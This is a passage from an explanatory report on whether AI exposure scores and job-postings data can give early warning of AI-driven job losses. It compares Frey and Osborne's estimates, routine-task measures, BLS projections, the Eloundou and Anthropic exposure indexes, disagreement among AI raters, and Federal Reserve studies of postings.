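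The ranking was therefore roughly right on average, but mass job loss did not follow. The ranking also had large exceptions. The OECD rated food preparation assistants most at risk, but their numbers grew faster than those of any other group except computing professionals. Frey and Osborne put personal care aides at high risk, but the number of aides in the United States nearly doubled in five years.

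Frey and Osborne wrote that they were estimating what computers could take over, not how many jobs employers would automate, but many readers took their 47 percent figure as a forecast of losses. An article in the *Monthly Labor Review*, the journal of the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), considered how unusual such losses would be. Losing 47 percent of jobs in 20 years would require employment to fall by about a quarter each decade. Between 1999 and 2018, only 15 percent of occupations shrank that fast, and they had held 9 percent of jobs at the start.

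### Routine work as a better predictor

An older, simpler ranking of occupations, based on how routine their tasks are, did better than Frey and Osborne's. Routine tasks, such as keeping records or doing standard calculations, follow explicit rules that a programmer can write down. Economists have classified occupations this way since the early 2000s, and the decline of routine jobs in the United States is the clearest case of a task-based measure identifying declining occupations.

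Coelli and Borland compared the two approaches across 701 US occupations. On their own, Frey and Osborne's probabilities were modestly linked to employment growth from 2013 to 2018, with an occupation at a probability of 1 growing 6.6 percentage points less than one at 0. When they also accounted for whether jobs were routine and whether they were manual, the difference shrank to 2.7 points and was no longer distinguishable from zero. Routine office and sales occupations grew by about 1 percent over the same period, while the other groups grew by 11 to 12 percent.

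Another routine-work index, based on task descriptions from around the 1970s, also outperformed Frey and Osborne's newer probabilities. Those probabilities are closely related to routineness, with a correlation of 0.79 in Atalay's data, where 1 would be a perfect match.

Routineness had an advantage, though, because it identified work that computers were already taking over, whereas Frey and Osborne had to guess what future tools would do. US investment in computing equipment and software rose from $33 billion in 1960 to $806 billion in 2019, adjusted for inflation. But routineness was a poor guide to routine manual jobs, such as operating machines, which grew about as fast as non-routine ones between 2013 and 2018.

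### Official projections and past trends

BLS publishes ten-year employment projections for every US occupation. Its economists first project the growth of the economy and of each industry. They then estimate employment in each occupation from each industry's mix of occupations, adjusted for expected changes in technology and staffing. Schools and career counselors use the results, so reliable projections would already serve as an early-warning system.

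BLS's *Occupational Projections Evaluation* reports that the agency correctly projected growth or decline for 86 percent of occupational groups from 2014 to 2024. But 18 of the 22 major groups grew in that decade, so guessing growth for every major group would have been right for 82 percent of them.

A harder test is whether the projections predicted shifts between occupations. BLS added up its errors in the employment shares of detailed occupations and got 19.6 percentage points. Assuming that no share would change gave an error of 21.1 points, which equals the change that actually happened, so the projections captured only about 7 percent of it. Atalay's results are more favorable. Across 100 broader groups, the projections accounted for 25.6 percent of the variation in growth between 2010 and 2019, and adding Frey and Osborne's probabilities raised this to 34 percent.

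Extending past trends is a tougher benchmark for forecasts than assuming no change. Anthropic, citing work by its economist Maxim Massenkoff, concludes that the official projections have added little predictive value beyond those trends. The *Monthly Labor Review* article has data for a small check of this conclusion. It lists 27 occupations that writers on automation often name as vulnerable, and for 26 of them it gives past growth, the BLS projection and the outcome.

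| Occupation | Growth 1999–2009 | BLS projection for 2008–18 | Actual growth 2008–18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telemarketers | −37% | −11% | −51% |
| Computer programmers | −30% | −3% | −41% |
| Surgeons, except eye surgeons | −8% | +17% | −30% |
| Journalists | −20% | −6% | −28% |
| Reservation and ticket agents | −36% | +8% | −21% |
| Loan officers | +49% | +10% | −4% |
| Customer service representatives | +23% | +18% | +32% |
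| Interpreters and translators | +193% | +22% | +49% |

Repeating the previous decade's growth rate would have come closer to the outcome than the BLS projection in 13 of the 26 occupations, and worse in the other 13. The trend figures have a slight advantage because they include one year after the projection's starting point. They also come from a survey that leaves out the self-employed. The old trend was closer to the outcome for all five occupations that shrank by more than a fifth, which are at the top of the table. BLS was better mainly at predicting that rapid growth would slow.

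Missing steep declines is the more serious fault in an early warning. The cause of a decline can also be hard to establish afterwards. Programmers and call-center workers were both standard examples of jobs that could move abroad, yet the number of programmers fell by two-fifths while the number of customer service representatives grew by a third. Part of the decline in programmers may come from employers giving similar jobs the title "software developer".

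### AI exposure before ChatGPT

The closest earlier test of today's AI exposure scores covers the years just before generative AI. Georgieff and Hyee (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Employment*, scored 36 occupations in 23 OECD countries by how much they rely on abilities in which AI improved between 2010 and 2015, such as recognizing patterns and ordering information. Business professionals had the highest scores and cleaners the lowest. They compared these scores with employment growth from 2012 to 2019, adjusting for other influences such as industrial robots, conventional software and the ease of moving jobs abroad.

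The study found no clear relationship between AI exposure and job growth across all occupations. Exposed occupations grew somewhat faster, but the difference disappeared with almost any adjustment. In the third of cases where workers used computers most, an increase of one standard deviation in the exposure score went with job growth 5.7 percentage points faster. Where few workers used computers, the same increase went with a working week about 13 minutes shorter, partly because more people worked part-time without wanting to. The result on hours was fragile and faded when the study compared only occupations within the same broad group.

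Georgieff and Hyee suggest that workers with digital skills could use AI to produce more and move on to more valuable tasks. Another possibility is that too few firms had deployed AI for it to displace many workers. In 2019, an average of only 0.24 percent of US job postings in each occupation asked for AI skills. That figure understates adoption, since people can use AI without such skills, but it still suggests that few firms had deployed it. The test is therefore weak evidence about the language models that came later.

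In studies of the years after 2022, a simple comparison of growth rates could miss AI's effect if exposed occupations were already growing faster than average and AI slowed them to the average rate.

In mid-2026 the economist Gad Levanon compared two widely used exposure scores with employment growth in 29 groups of white-collar occupations from 2023 to 2025. The correlation was +0.28 for one score and +0.05 for the other, but it should have been clearly negative if the scores identified jobs that AI was about to eliminate. Employment of managers, engineers and lawyers kept growing, although the scores rate them as highly exposed. Clerical employment did shrink. Employment of customer service representatives went from growing 3.2 percent a year in 2015–2019 to shrinking 4.2 percent a year, measured relative to the industries that employ them.

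Levanon argues that jobs are vulnerable when an employer can specify the output and check it without relying on a person's judgment or accountability. This resembles the routine-work ranking, but it also covers skilled work such as translation. He formed this explanation after seeing which occupations had declined, and he cannot separate the effect of AI from that of a general slowdown in office hiring. However, he has made a testable forecast that claims adjusters, cost estimators, and compensation and benefits specialists, which were still growing or roughly flat in his data, will start shrinking within two to three years.

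## How are AI exposure scores built, and how far do they disagree?

The two exposure scores in Levanon's comparison covered the same occupations but tracked job growth differently. Researchers can't observe exposure directly, so they infer it from task descriptions, the judgments of people or AI models, or records of AI use. Their choices affect which occupations appear on a watch list.

### Could a language model halve the time?

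The most cited exposure score comes from *GPTs are GPTs*, which Tyna Eloundou, Sam Manning, Pamela Mishkin and Daniel Rock released in 2023. Human raters and OpenAI's GPT-4 sorted more than 19,000 O*NET tasks into four classes, based on whether access to a language model would let a worker finish each task in half the time or less at the same quality.

| Class | What it would take to halve the time | Points |
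|---|---|---|
| E0 | Nothing available would do it | 0 |
| E1 | The language model alone | 1 |
| E2 | Extra software built on the model, such as a tool that searches company records | 0.5 |
| E3 | The ability to interpret or create images | 0.5 |

An occupation's score, called beta, is the share of its tasks in E1 plus half the combined share in E2 and E3, with core tasks weighted more heavily than supplemental ones. It measures potential time savings.

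*Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) reports that in GPT-4's ratings, which later studies mostly use, 13.5 percent of tasks are in E1 and 41.4 percent are in E2 or E3. The average score is therefore about 0.34, and about 60 percent of it comes from the E2 and E3 tasks, which the language model could not speed up enough by itself.

The invented property claims adjuster illustrates how the averaging works. The adjuster has ten tasks and spends 25 of 40 weekly hours on the in-person ones. Suppose raters put the in-person tasks, interviews and negotiation in E0 and classify the rest as follows.

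| Task | Class | Points | Hours a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the claim report | E1 | 1 | 4 |
| Estimate repair costs | E2 | 0.5 | 4 |
| Check what the policy covers | E2 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Update claim records | E2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Six other tasks | E0 | 0 | 29 |

If every task counts equally, the ten tasks total 2.5 points and beta is 0.25. If tasks are weighted by the hours they take, beta is 7.5 divided by 40, or 0.19.

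### What it means that the ratings date from 2023

The raters had to imagine the AI of early 2023, a model that could read at most 2,000 words at a time and knew no recent facts. A 2026 assistant can browse the web, fill in forms and edit spreadsheets. For example, GPT-4 put gathering data on competitors' prices in E2 because it seemed to need extra software, but an assistant can now do much of it directly. *AI Exposure Scores* (2026) notes that Eloundou and her co-authors described these limits themselves, but that others often leave out the warnings when they reuse the scores. Employment studies published in 2026 still rely on the scores.

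*AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* (2025) compared older and newer AI models as raters and found that the older ones scored tasks about 0.1 lower. Mouchel and his colleagues at MIT got a more complicated result when they re-rated all 18,796 occupation-task pairs in O*NET 30.2, using seven AI models that anyone can download and a rubric describing the assistants of 2026.

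In one version, the models received little more than the task and a description of the occupation, and the average score was 0.47, a third higher than the 2023 figure of 0.35. In another, they also received up to five passages from news stories and research abstracts about AI, six survey answers about working conditions, and an instruction to break the task into steps and judge it by the steps that take the most time. The average fell to 0.31. In that version, six of the seven models still put more tasks in E1 than GPT-4 had, but they put only 12 to 24 percent in E2 or E3.

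Some of the reversals look like corrections. GPT-4 had put flight attendants announcing delays and phlebotomists explaining how they collect samples in E1. Both tasks scored 0 in the new ratings because they consist mostly of being present and talking. But the seven models are small and were judging what much larger systems can do, they rated each task only once, and no one with experience in the occupations checked the labels.

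The new ratings rarely use the E2 and E3 classes, so the half point that these classes earn greatly affects the comparison. The half point is a convention for how much credit a task should get today for software that nobody has built yet, and data cannot determine the right amount. Mouchel and his colleagues varied this credit and counted the US workers in occupations scoring above 0.5.

| Points for E2 and E3 | Workers above 0.5, 2023 ratings | Workers above 0.5, new ratings with evidence |
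|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 million | 13.9 million |
| 0.25 | 10.5 million | 23.9 million |
| 0.5 (usual) | 36.2 million | 39.0 million |
| 0.75 | 61.5 million | 46.0 million |
| 1 | 74.1 million | 48.7 million |

The same 2023 ratings can produce a count of 5 million or 74 million "exposed" American workers, depending on how the ratings are weighted. A headline count is nearly meaningless without the weighting used.

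### Scores based on what people use AI for

Feasibility scores don't measure whether anyone uses AI for a task. The Anthropic Economic Index does, but only for Anthropic's products. Anthropic's software matches anonymized Claude conversations to the O*NET task closest in meaning, and the company publishes how many fall under each task. Its five releases between December 2024 and February 2026 cover consumer use, and the last three also cover the API, which businesses use to connect Claude to their own software.

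Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), in *Labor market impacts of AI*, combined two of these releases, with data from August and November 2025, with the Eloundou ratings. They call the result observed exposure. Each task gets a score between 0 and 1:

Task score = (at least 100 work-related uses) × (beta of at least 0.5) × automation factor

Each of the first two terms is 1 if its condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. A hundred uses is about 0.0025 percent of Claude traffic. The automation factor is 0.5 plus half the share of uses that are automated. A use is automated if the user hands the task over instead of working through it with Claude, and all API use counts as automated. An occupation's observed exposure is the average of its task scores, weighted by the time each task takes.

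Suppose Claude's logs contain 1,000 work-related uses for writing claim reports, 40 percent of them automated. They also contain 300 uses for checking insurance policies, all through the API, and 60 for estimating repair costs. Report writing scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7. Policy checking scores 1 even though its beta is 0.5, because beta only determines whether a task counts and does not scale its score. Cost estimation scores 0 because 60 uses are too few. The adjuster's observed exposure is (4 × 0.7 + 2 × 1) ÷ 40, or 0.12, compared with a time-weighted beta of 0.19.

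The gap is much wider in real data. According to the Eloundou ratings, language models could speed up 94 percent of the tasks in computer and mathematical occupations, but observed exposure there was 33 percent. A task in which Claude only assists counts half, so people may use Claude for more than a third of this work. Computer programmers had the highest observed exposure of any occupation, at 75 percent, and data entry keyers reached 67 percent. Thirty percent of US workers, including cooks and lifeguards, were in occupations with no measured exposure.

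A task may score zero because AI can't do it, because employers are slow or legally unable to adopt AI, or because people use a different product. Lawyers, for example, often use specialized legal services, which Claude's logs can't capture. GPT-4 put authorizing drug refills in E1, and Massenkoff and McCrory think that rating is probably right, although they never observed Claude doing the task. Only 1,354 of the 17,992 tasks in the published file score above zero.

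The formula gives a score of zero to any task with a beta below 0.5, however much people use Claude for it. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026), which compares seven exposure models, reports that about 44 percent of tasks fall below that threshold. So if GPT-4 rated a task too low in 2023, the error carries over into a measure meant to record current use.

Observed exposure adds information to the older ratings. Among tasks that GPT-4 rated as feasible, the 2023 ratings placed a task that people use Claude for above one they don't use it for just 54 percent of the time, counting ties as half. Guessing would give 50 percent. Mouchel and colleagues got 64 to 67 percent with their new ratings. The 2023 ratings separate office work from manual work fairly well, but they are poor at predicting which office tasks AI reaches first.

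### Agreement between different methods

Other researchers have scored exposure without asking anyone to estimate time savings. Felten, Raj and Seamans linked progress in AI to the abilities that each occupation requires. Their index has a correlation of 0.83 with a language-model exposure score in *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026). Michael Webb compared the text of AI patents with task descriptions. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (Schaal, 2025) reports a correlation of only 0.31 between his index and the Felten index. Schaal's index scores tasks on traits such as how much training data exists and how much unwritten knowledge they need, and it has a correlation of 0.72 with the Eloundou score.

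High correlations between exposure scores are reassuring only if the scores agree because they all measure AI. Rai argues in *Do AI Occupational-Exposure Scores Measure AI?* that the Felten and Eloundou scores largely measure how much mental work an occupation involves, while Webb's does not. Any two scores that rank accountants above roofers will be strongly correlated, even if neither captures much about AI. Both will also be correlated with a fall in office employment that has nothing to do with AI.

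### Ratings that depend on the rater

Eloundou and her co-authors used one AI model as a rater, so the obvious test is to change the model and nothing else. Yin, Vu and Persico (2026), in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, gave the same rubric and tasks to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5. Average exposure ranged from 0.14 to 0.51, and the models agreed on as few as 57 percent of the labels. The share of occupations at high risk was 3 percent according to one model and 51 percent according to another, as Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?* reports. For economists, exposure was 10 percent with GPT-4 as the rater, just over 50 percent with GPT-5 and 80 percent with Claude, according to FT中文网's *Who decides which jobs AI will take?*

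These differences carry over to estimates of AI's effect on jobs. When Yin and colleagues ran the same comparison of employment before and after ChatGPT with each set of ratings, the size of the estimated effect varied 2.4-fold. At the county level, switching ratings changed the estimate from a clear loss of jobs to a small gain indistinguishable from zero.

In tests with other rubrics, raters agree more on the order of occupations than on the level of exposure. In *Global Automation Atlas* (2026), two AI raters with identical instructions labeled 18,169 tasks on a four-level scale. Their labels matched for 48 percent of tasks and were within one level for 95 percent. Eight models rating public-sector tasks had pairwise rank correlations of 0.71 to 0.87, but agreed less on the scores themselves. Correlations among Schaal's three models ranged from 0.60 to 0.81, and the weakest model tended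 to score any job with "technician" in its title too high.

Raters agree most closely in *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026), which scores whether AI could learn a task through reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and feedback. Across occupations, the scores from each of the two alternative models had a correlation of about 0.97 with those from the main model. One reason is that occupation scores average over many tasks, so some disagreements about single tasks cancel out. The paper's different rubric probably also contributes to the agreement. However, one model's average score was 33 while the others' were 29, so a fixed cut-off would still produce different counts of exposed occupations.

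The same AI model can also rate the same task differently. A setting called temperature controls how random a model's answers are. When Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) raised it from 0 to 1 in *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors*, more than 20 percent of labels changed. When they also gave the models passages about what AI can currently do, fewer than 1.6 percent changed. *The Delegation Divide* (2026), which used a different rubric and no such passages, had two recent Claude models rate 100 tasks twice. Both were consistent, with agreement scores of 0.97 and 0.88 out of 1.

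Evidence made the labels more consistent, but it is less clear that it made them more accurate. In the study of evidence-based ratings, human and AI judges preferred the evidence-based label in over 72 percent of the cases where it differed from the label without evidence. Mouchel and his colleagues later ran similar comparisons against the 2023 labels but did not count the results, because they had chosen the tasks partly because their own labels looked better on them. They also found that supplying evidence lowered the scores without improving the ranking of tasks.

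Agreement between raters is also a weak check because AI models learn from much of the same text and may share the same mistaken ideas about a job. Yin and her co-authors call the approach circular because it uses the technology under study as the measuring instrument.

### Old tasks, missing hours and mismatched codes

Raters can only judge the tasks that O*NET lists, and the list includes outdated tasks and omits new ones. In 2026, its entry for telephone operators still included watching signal lights on a switchboard, which GPT-4 rated E1. If an accountant now spends an hour a day checking reports that AI drafted, no score will reflect that work until the list does. Existing ratings also become outdated when O*NET changes its list. Of the 18,796 occupation-task pairs that Mouchel and his colleagues scored, 591, or about 3 percent, had no matching 2023 label, probably in most cases because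 O*NET had added or reworded the task. These gaps have little effect on an average across the economy, but they affect the newest tasks.

O*NET does not record how many hours each task takes, so anyone building an index has to estimate them. Eloundou and her co-authors relied on the distinction between core and supplemental tasks, Anthropic had Claude estimate the hours, and the MIT group derived them from workers' survey answers about how often they do each task. In the adjuster example, the choice of weights moved beta from 0.25 to 0.19. Across all occupations the effect seems modest, since both the Eloundou team and Anthropic reported that their results barely depended on the weights. The weights could still matter for an occupation in which one task takes up most of the day.

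Researchers then have to attach the scores to employment data that use other occupation codes. O*NET 30.2 has 923 occupations, which map to 798 broader codes in official employment statistics. Of these, 756 have an Anthropic score, and 750 have figures for both wages and employment, so few occupations are lost. Household surveys are harder to match. Yin and Ogut (2026), in *Who Uses AI?*, needed a conversion table to link five of their ten exposure scores to the American Community Survey, a large yearly Census Bureau survey, and could keep only 65.9 percent of their sample. The people they lost were better educated: 47 percent had a bachelor's degree, compared with 31 percent of those who remained. Losing many graduates in the conversion weakens any test of AI's effect on graduate jobs.

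### Who uses the platform

Claude's customers differ from the workforce as a whole. Computer and mathematical occupations account for 32 percent of consumer conversations with Claude and 52 percent of business use through the API, but only 3.4 percent of US employment. Food preparation workers make up 8.8 percent of employment but 0.7 percent of conversations.

The mix also changes as Anthropic launches products. Between the first and fifth releases of the Anthropic Economic Index, 42 percent of occupations moved to a different quarter of the exposure ranking. Yin and Ogut think this mostly reflects changes in who was using Claude, for example after the coding tool Claude Code launched. Anyone tracking the scores would have trouble telling such a change from the spread of AI to new kinds of work.

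Yin and Ogut tested how much the choice of score matters by running the same comparison of employment before and after ChatGPT with ten exposure scores based on Claude or Microsoft Copilot. The comparison covered 13.1 million survey records from 2015 to 2024. All ten estimates were negative, but the largest was 1.9 times the smallest. With the earliest consumer data from Claude, an increase in exposure of one standard deviation went with a fall in employment of 0.12 percentage points, compared with 0.22 points with the latest data. Scores built from API use instead of consumer use gave positive estimates at each of the three releases that report both, but these were too small to distinguish from zero.

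Yin and Ogut then adjusted the scores so that each occupation counted according to its share of the US workforce. The estimated fall in employment shrank by 42 percent for Copilot and by 93 percent for the score that combines Claude use with the Eloundou ratings. This is strong evidence that the estimates depend on who the customers are, but weaker evidence that the true effect is close to zero, because the adjustment pushes large occupations up the ranking. Cashiers, for example, came out among the most exposed workers, which seems to be because there are so many of them. In six of the ten cases, employment in exposed occupations was also on a different path before ChatGPT, so none of the estimates isolates AI's effect.

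The published version of observed exposure may be less sensitive to Anthropic's customer base than these tests suggest. Yin and Ogut describe a score in which each additional conversation counts, but in Anthropic's formula, uses of a task beyond 100 don't affect the score. But occupations whose workers rarely use Claude can still miss that threshold.

Matching conversations to tasks adds another source of error. More than 15 percent of ChatGPT conversations are assigned to the O*NET task of editing written materials, although only 1.6 percent of workers are in occupations that list it. Yin and Ogut take these figures from work by Alexander Bick and co-authors, who compared the logs with a survey of workers and found a correlation below 0.4 between the two measures of AI use.

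Calibrating other scores to usage logs gives them the same bias. The MIT group combined its seven raters so that the result matched Claude use as closely as possible. Because 92 percent of tasks had no recorded use, the procedure gave half the weight to the model with the lowest ratings. The share of the lowest-paid fifth of workers in occupations scoring above 0.5 fell from 4.7 percent under the 2023 ratings to 0.5 percent in the final index, while the share for the highest-paid fifth rose from 34 to 38 percent. Some of that shift may be accurate, but a retraining program that used the index would shift toward better-paid workers partly because they are the ones who use Claude.

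### Customer service representatives in three rankings

Customer service representatives are among the occupations that people most often expect AI to displace, and their position depends heavily on the index.

| Ranking | Position of customer service representatives |
|---|---|
| Observed exposure, as Anthropic published it | 2nd |
| Yin and Ogut's version, weighted by Claude conversations | Roughly 150th |
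| The same version, adjusted to the US workforce | At or near the top |

Anthropic's ranking of customer service representatives reflects how much of their working time goes to tasks that businesses now run through the API. Yin and Ogut's version ranks them far lower because they account for few conversations relative to their number. Adjusting for that raises them 145 places, while statistical assistants, who had been near the top, fall 340. An agency that watched the 100 most exposed occupations would include customer service under Anthropic's ranking and the adjusted one, but not under Yin and Ogut's unadjusted ranking.

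Changing the raters can have as large an effect. The score for court reporters fell from 0.96 in the 2023 ratings to 0.21 in the MIT group's usage-adjusted index, and the score for paralegals rose from 0.53 to 0.86.

### What errors in a score do to the estimated effect

Suppose a score equals true exposure plus random error, so that some occupations score too high and others too low for no systematic reason. Some occupations in the "exposed" group then don't belong there, and the difference between the groups looks smaller than it is. The formula is

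Estimated effect = true effect × V ÷ (V + E)

where V is the variance of true exposure across occupations and E is the variance of the error. If E is a quarter of V, the estimate is 80 percent of the true effect, and a real 5 percent loss of jobs looks like a 4 percent loss.

If two raters are equally accurate and their errors are unrelated, the correlation between their scores equals this same fraction, V ÷ (V + E). The measured effect would then be 60 percent of the true effect at a correlation of 0.60, the lowest in Schaal's comparison, and 97 percent at a correlation of 0.97. The actual shrinkage is probably greater, because AI raters share some of their errors, which raises the correlation without making the scores more accurate.

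Random error makes a warning system miss displacement, but on average it does not create displacement where there is none. Non-random error can. Yin and Ogut derive a more general formula:

Estimated effect = true effect × λκ ÷ (λ²κ + 1)

Here λ is the number of points the score rises for each point of true exposure, and κ is the variance of true exposure divided by the variance of the remaining error. When λ is 1, the estimate shrinks as before, and with κ at 9 it is 90 percent of the true effect. With the same κ, the estimate is 138 percent of the true effect if the score understates differences between occupations (λ = 0.5) and 49 percent if it exaggerates them (λ = 2).

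Researchers can remove this distortion of scale by measuring effects per standard deviation of the score, as Yin and Ogut did, but error related to other causes of job loss would remain. Suppose AI has no effect on employment, while higher interest rates reduce software jobs by 5 percent and don't affect other jobs. A score built from logs full of programmers' conversations would rank software jobs as the most exposed, so researchers comparing jobs by score would attribute the 5 percent loss to AI. Collecting more conversations from the same customers would only make the wrong estimate more precise.

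Yin and her co-authors recommend that studies report their results with several raters. This protects against one model's quirks, and a finding that changes sign with the rater is not a sound basis for a warning. Using several raters offers little protection against errors that the scores share. If most scores rate office work as the most exposed, a slump in office hiring caused by something other than AI will look like displacement in all of those scores.

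## Do job postings move before employment does?

An exposure score ranks occupations by the extent to which AI could do their tasks, and the ranking changes only when someone repeats the ratings. Detecting displacement also requires a measure that changes from month to month. Job postings are an obvious candidate because most employers advertise a job before they fill it and the data arrive within days. But a posting index goes through several processing steps, and each can create a rise or fall that doesn't reflect a change in the number of jobs on offer.

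### From advertisements to an index

Most of the recent US studies use data from Lightcast. Lightcast's *Job Posting Analytics (JPA) Methodology* describes how the company turns advertisements into postings:

1. Software visits job boards and company websites and copies the ads. Lightcast has drawn on more than 220,000 sources over the years.
2. The software removes duplicates, because employers often advertise one job on several sites. Ads with matching titles, companies and locations count as one posting if they appear within 60 days. Up to 80 percent of ads drop out as duplicates.
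3. Each posting gets an occupation code. Rules written by Lightcast's staff come first, and a machine learning model codes whatever the rules don't cover.
4. A posting stays active until its ads disappear, or for 120 days at most.

A job that an employer advertises on different sites every day for a year therefore counts as six postings. Researchers can count either the postings that first appeared in a given month or all active postings. The count of new postings should fall sooner in a hiring freeze, because the active count still includes ads up to four months old.

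Indeed's Hiring Lab publishes a daily index of job postings, set to 100 on February 1, 2020. The index is a seven-day average, adjusted for seasonal swings estimated from the previous three years. The Conference Board, a business research group, has counted job ads since 1951. Its index in *HWOL Index Declining* excludes job boards that enter or exit the data, because a new board raises the count without adding any jobs.

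The choice of weights also matters. If postings for nurses double from 1,000 to 2,000 while postings for paralegals halve from 100 to 50, the total rises by 86 percent, but the average of the two growth rates is 25 percent. The total is the better guide to the number of openings, and the average to how a typical occupation is doing.

Occupation codes are probably the weakest part of the postings data. Work Shift, a publication on education and work, reports a test in which four public programs that assign occupations from job titles picked the right detailed occupation for only 30 to 49 percent of titles. Commercial vendors may do better, but most don't publish their error rates. If miscoding is random, it mixes exposed and unexposed jobs and makes any gap between them look smaller, just as random errors in the exposure score do. *Extracting O*NET Features from the NLx Corpus* (2025) used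 openly documented methods to extract tasks and occupation codes from 155 million ads in the National Labor Exchange, so researchers can inspect its coding.

### Three signals in the same ads

Suppose an insurer normally advertises 20 claims adjuster jobs a quarter, 8 of them for beginners. It might reduce the number of postings to 15, change their seniority by keeping the total at 20 but advertising only 3 jobs for beginners, or change only their content by no longer listing "write claim reports" among the duties. An index that counts postings and gives each occupation a fixed exposure score detects only the first of these changes.

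In a 2022 study that predates ChatGPT, Daron Acemoglu, David Autor, Joe Hazell and Pascual Restrepo examined US online vacancies since 2010. They found that establishments whose work suited the AI of the time advertised for more AI specialists, cut their other hiring and changed the skills they asked for. They detected no effect on employment or wages across whole occupations or industries. A real change in some employers' postings can therefore be too small to show up in overall employment.

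### Two Federal Reserve banks, one data source

Two regional Federal Reserve banks studied the number of job postings in 2026. Both used Lightcast data and exposure scores that Anthropic built from Claude usage, but they drew opposite conclusions.

*Do Job Postings Show Early Labor‑Market Effects of AI?* (2026), a post on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog, compared quarterly job postings from 2018 to 2025 in occupations with an AI exposure score of at least 0.2 with postings in all other occupations. Postings in the exposed occupations fell relative to the rest. But the gap began to open before 2022, showed no clear break after ChatGPT's release, and stopped widening after 2023. If AI were gradually displacing workers, the gap should have kept growing. The researchers concluded that AI may have contributed to the hiring slowdown but was not its main cause.

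*Job postings show early signs of AI automation impact*, by Dodini and Smith at the Dallas Fed, compares occupations within the same industry in Texas. For each additional 10 percentage points in the share of an occupation's tasks that AI can automate, postings were 5 percent lower by the end of 2023 and about 8 percent lower by early 2025. Results for the whole country were similar. Firms that advertised throughout the period cut their postings by about as much, so the decline is unlikely to have come from firms closing or from new firms that need fewer people. Dodini and Smith estimate that AI reduced total Texas postings by only 1.8 percent in 2024 and 2.6 percent in 2025.

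Both banks found fewer postings for exposed occupations, but they disagree about whether AI is the reason. Comparing jobs within an industry removes the effect of a general slump in technology companies, but not the effect of a decline already under way for, say, programmers in every industry. The New York result suggests there was such a decline, and a method that measures changes from ChatGPT's release would count its continuation as an effect of AI. However, the New York comparison puts an occupation with an exposure score of 0.2 in the same group as programmers, who score 0.75. This could dilute an effect limited to the most exposed jobs, although the results were similar with other cut-offs.

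In mid-2026 Indeed Hiring Lab wrote that the link between AI exposure and postings "appears to be flipping" from job destruction to job creation. Fortune (2026) reported that software development postings on the job site Indeed rose 14 percent in the year to April 2026, and that more than 47 percent of them mentioned AI. The rise doesn't show that postings have recovered, since a series that had fallen by half and then gained 14 percent would still be 43 percent below its starting point. Mentions of AI are also weak evidence. Axios' *The labor market's surprising bright spot* (2026) reports that Indeed's researchers found about a quarter of the ads that mention AI do so for show, with phrases such as "we are an AI-first company". Other evidence from late 2026 is gloomier. *AI and employment* (Gibson, 2026) describes a report that found a growing decline in vacancies in the occupations most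 at risk, including positions that require several years' experience.

### The 2022 peak and the choice of base month

US job postings peaked in the spring of 2022. American Default's *Indeed Job Postings Index (US)*, which republishes Indeed's series, gives 161.2 for March 2022 and 100.2 for June 2026. Postings in June 2026 were level with February 2020, 5 percent below June 2025 and 38 percent below March 2022, so how weak they look depends on the comparison month.

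Part of the peak reflected a real shortage of workers after the pandemic, but some of it may have been extra advertising. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Indicators of Labour Demand* (2013) points out that employers who struggle to find people may advertise the same vacancy in more places or more often, which would help explain why ads swing more widely than vacancies. Removing duplicates only partly corrects for this.

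In *Looking for the Ladder*, Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) used 238 million Lightcast postings from September 2019 to August 2025. Postings for the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022, more than six months before ChatGPT could have had any effect, and fell sharply for the rest of that year. The Federal Reserve also began raising interest rates in March 2022. Both economists work for Google, which sells AI, but their finding on timing fits the New York Fed's.

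The comparison depends on the base month, as these invented figures show. Suppose postings in exposed occupations stood at 100 in February 2020, 210 in March 2022, 150 in October 2022 and 105 in mid-2026, while postings in other occupations stood at 100, 140, 140 and 112 at the same times.

| Base month | Exposed occupations | Other occupations | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2020 | +5% | +12% | 7 |
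| March 2022 | −50% | −20% | 30 |
| October 2022 | −30% | −20% | 10 |

All three rows use the same data. October 2022 is the usual base for studies of generative AI, including Revelio Labs' *AI Labor Market Tracker* (2026), because it is the last full month before ChatGPT's release. In this example, though, exposed postings were already falling steeply by then and had lost 60 of the 105 points they would lose after the peak. A monitor that uses October 2022 therefore has to show the earlier years too, and test for a change in slope instead of a gap.

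### Are junior postings falling faster?

Many people expect AI to hit beginners hardest, so a fall in junior postings relative to senior ones would be an especially useful signal. No clear fall of this kind has appeared so far. Iscenko and Curto Millet found that junior and senior postings in the most exposed occupations had fallen roughly in parallel since spring 2022, with junior postings stabilizing sooner. The New York Fed also found no divergence up to 2025. LinkedIn figures from July 2025, which Iscenko and Curto Millet cite, show entry-level hiring 23 percent below its pre-pandemic rate and all hiring 18 percent below. But these figures cover hires across the economy, so they are weak evidence about exposed occupations.

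Payroll records, by contrast, show employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations falling from November 2022. Iscenko and Curto Millet explain how a general hiring freeze can look like displacement of young workers, even without any bias against beginners. If an occupation has equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65, and its employers hire and dismiss nobody for a year, the group aged 22 to 25 shrinks by a quarter, because its 25-year-olds turn 26 and no new 22-year-olds join. Older groups also lose their oldest members, but younger workers age into them.

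The ratio of junior to senior postings could miss cuts in jobs open to beginners, because Lightcast labels a posting junior or senior only if its title or text contains clear wording. In a sample of 9.4 million Lightcast postings drawn by Purdue University researchers, 7 percent were junior, 6 percent were senior and 87 percent were labeled "intermediate" by default. Many of those default jobs are open to beginners. Dodini and Smith report that fewer than half of firms' typical ads explicitly ask for more than two years' experience.

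### How much of the change happens inside occupations?

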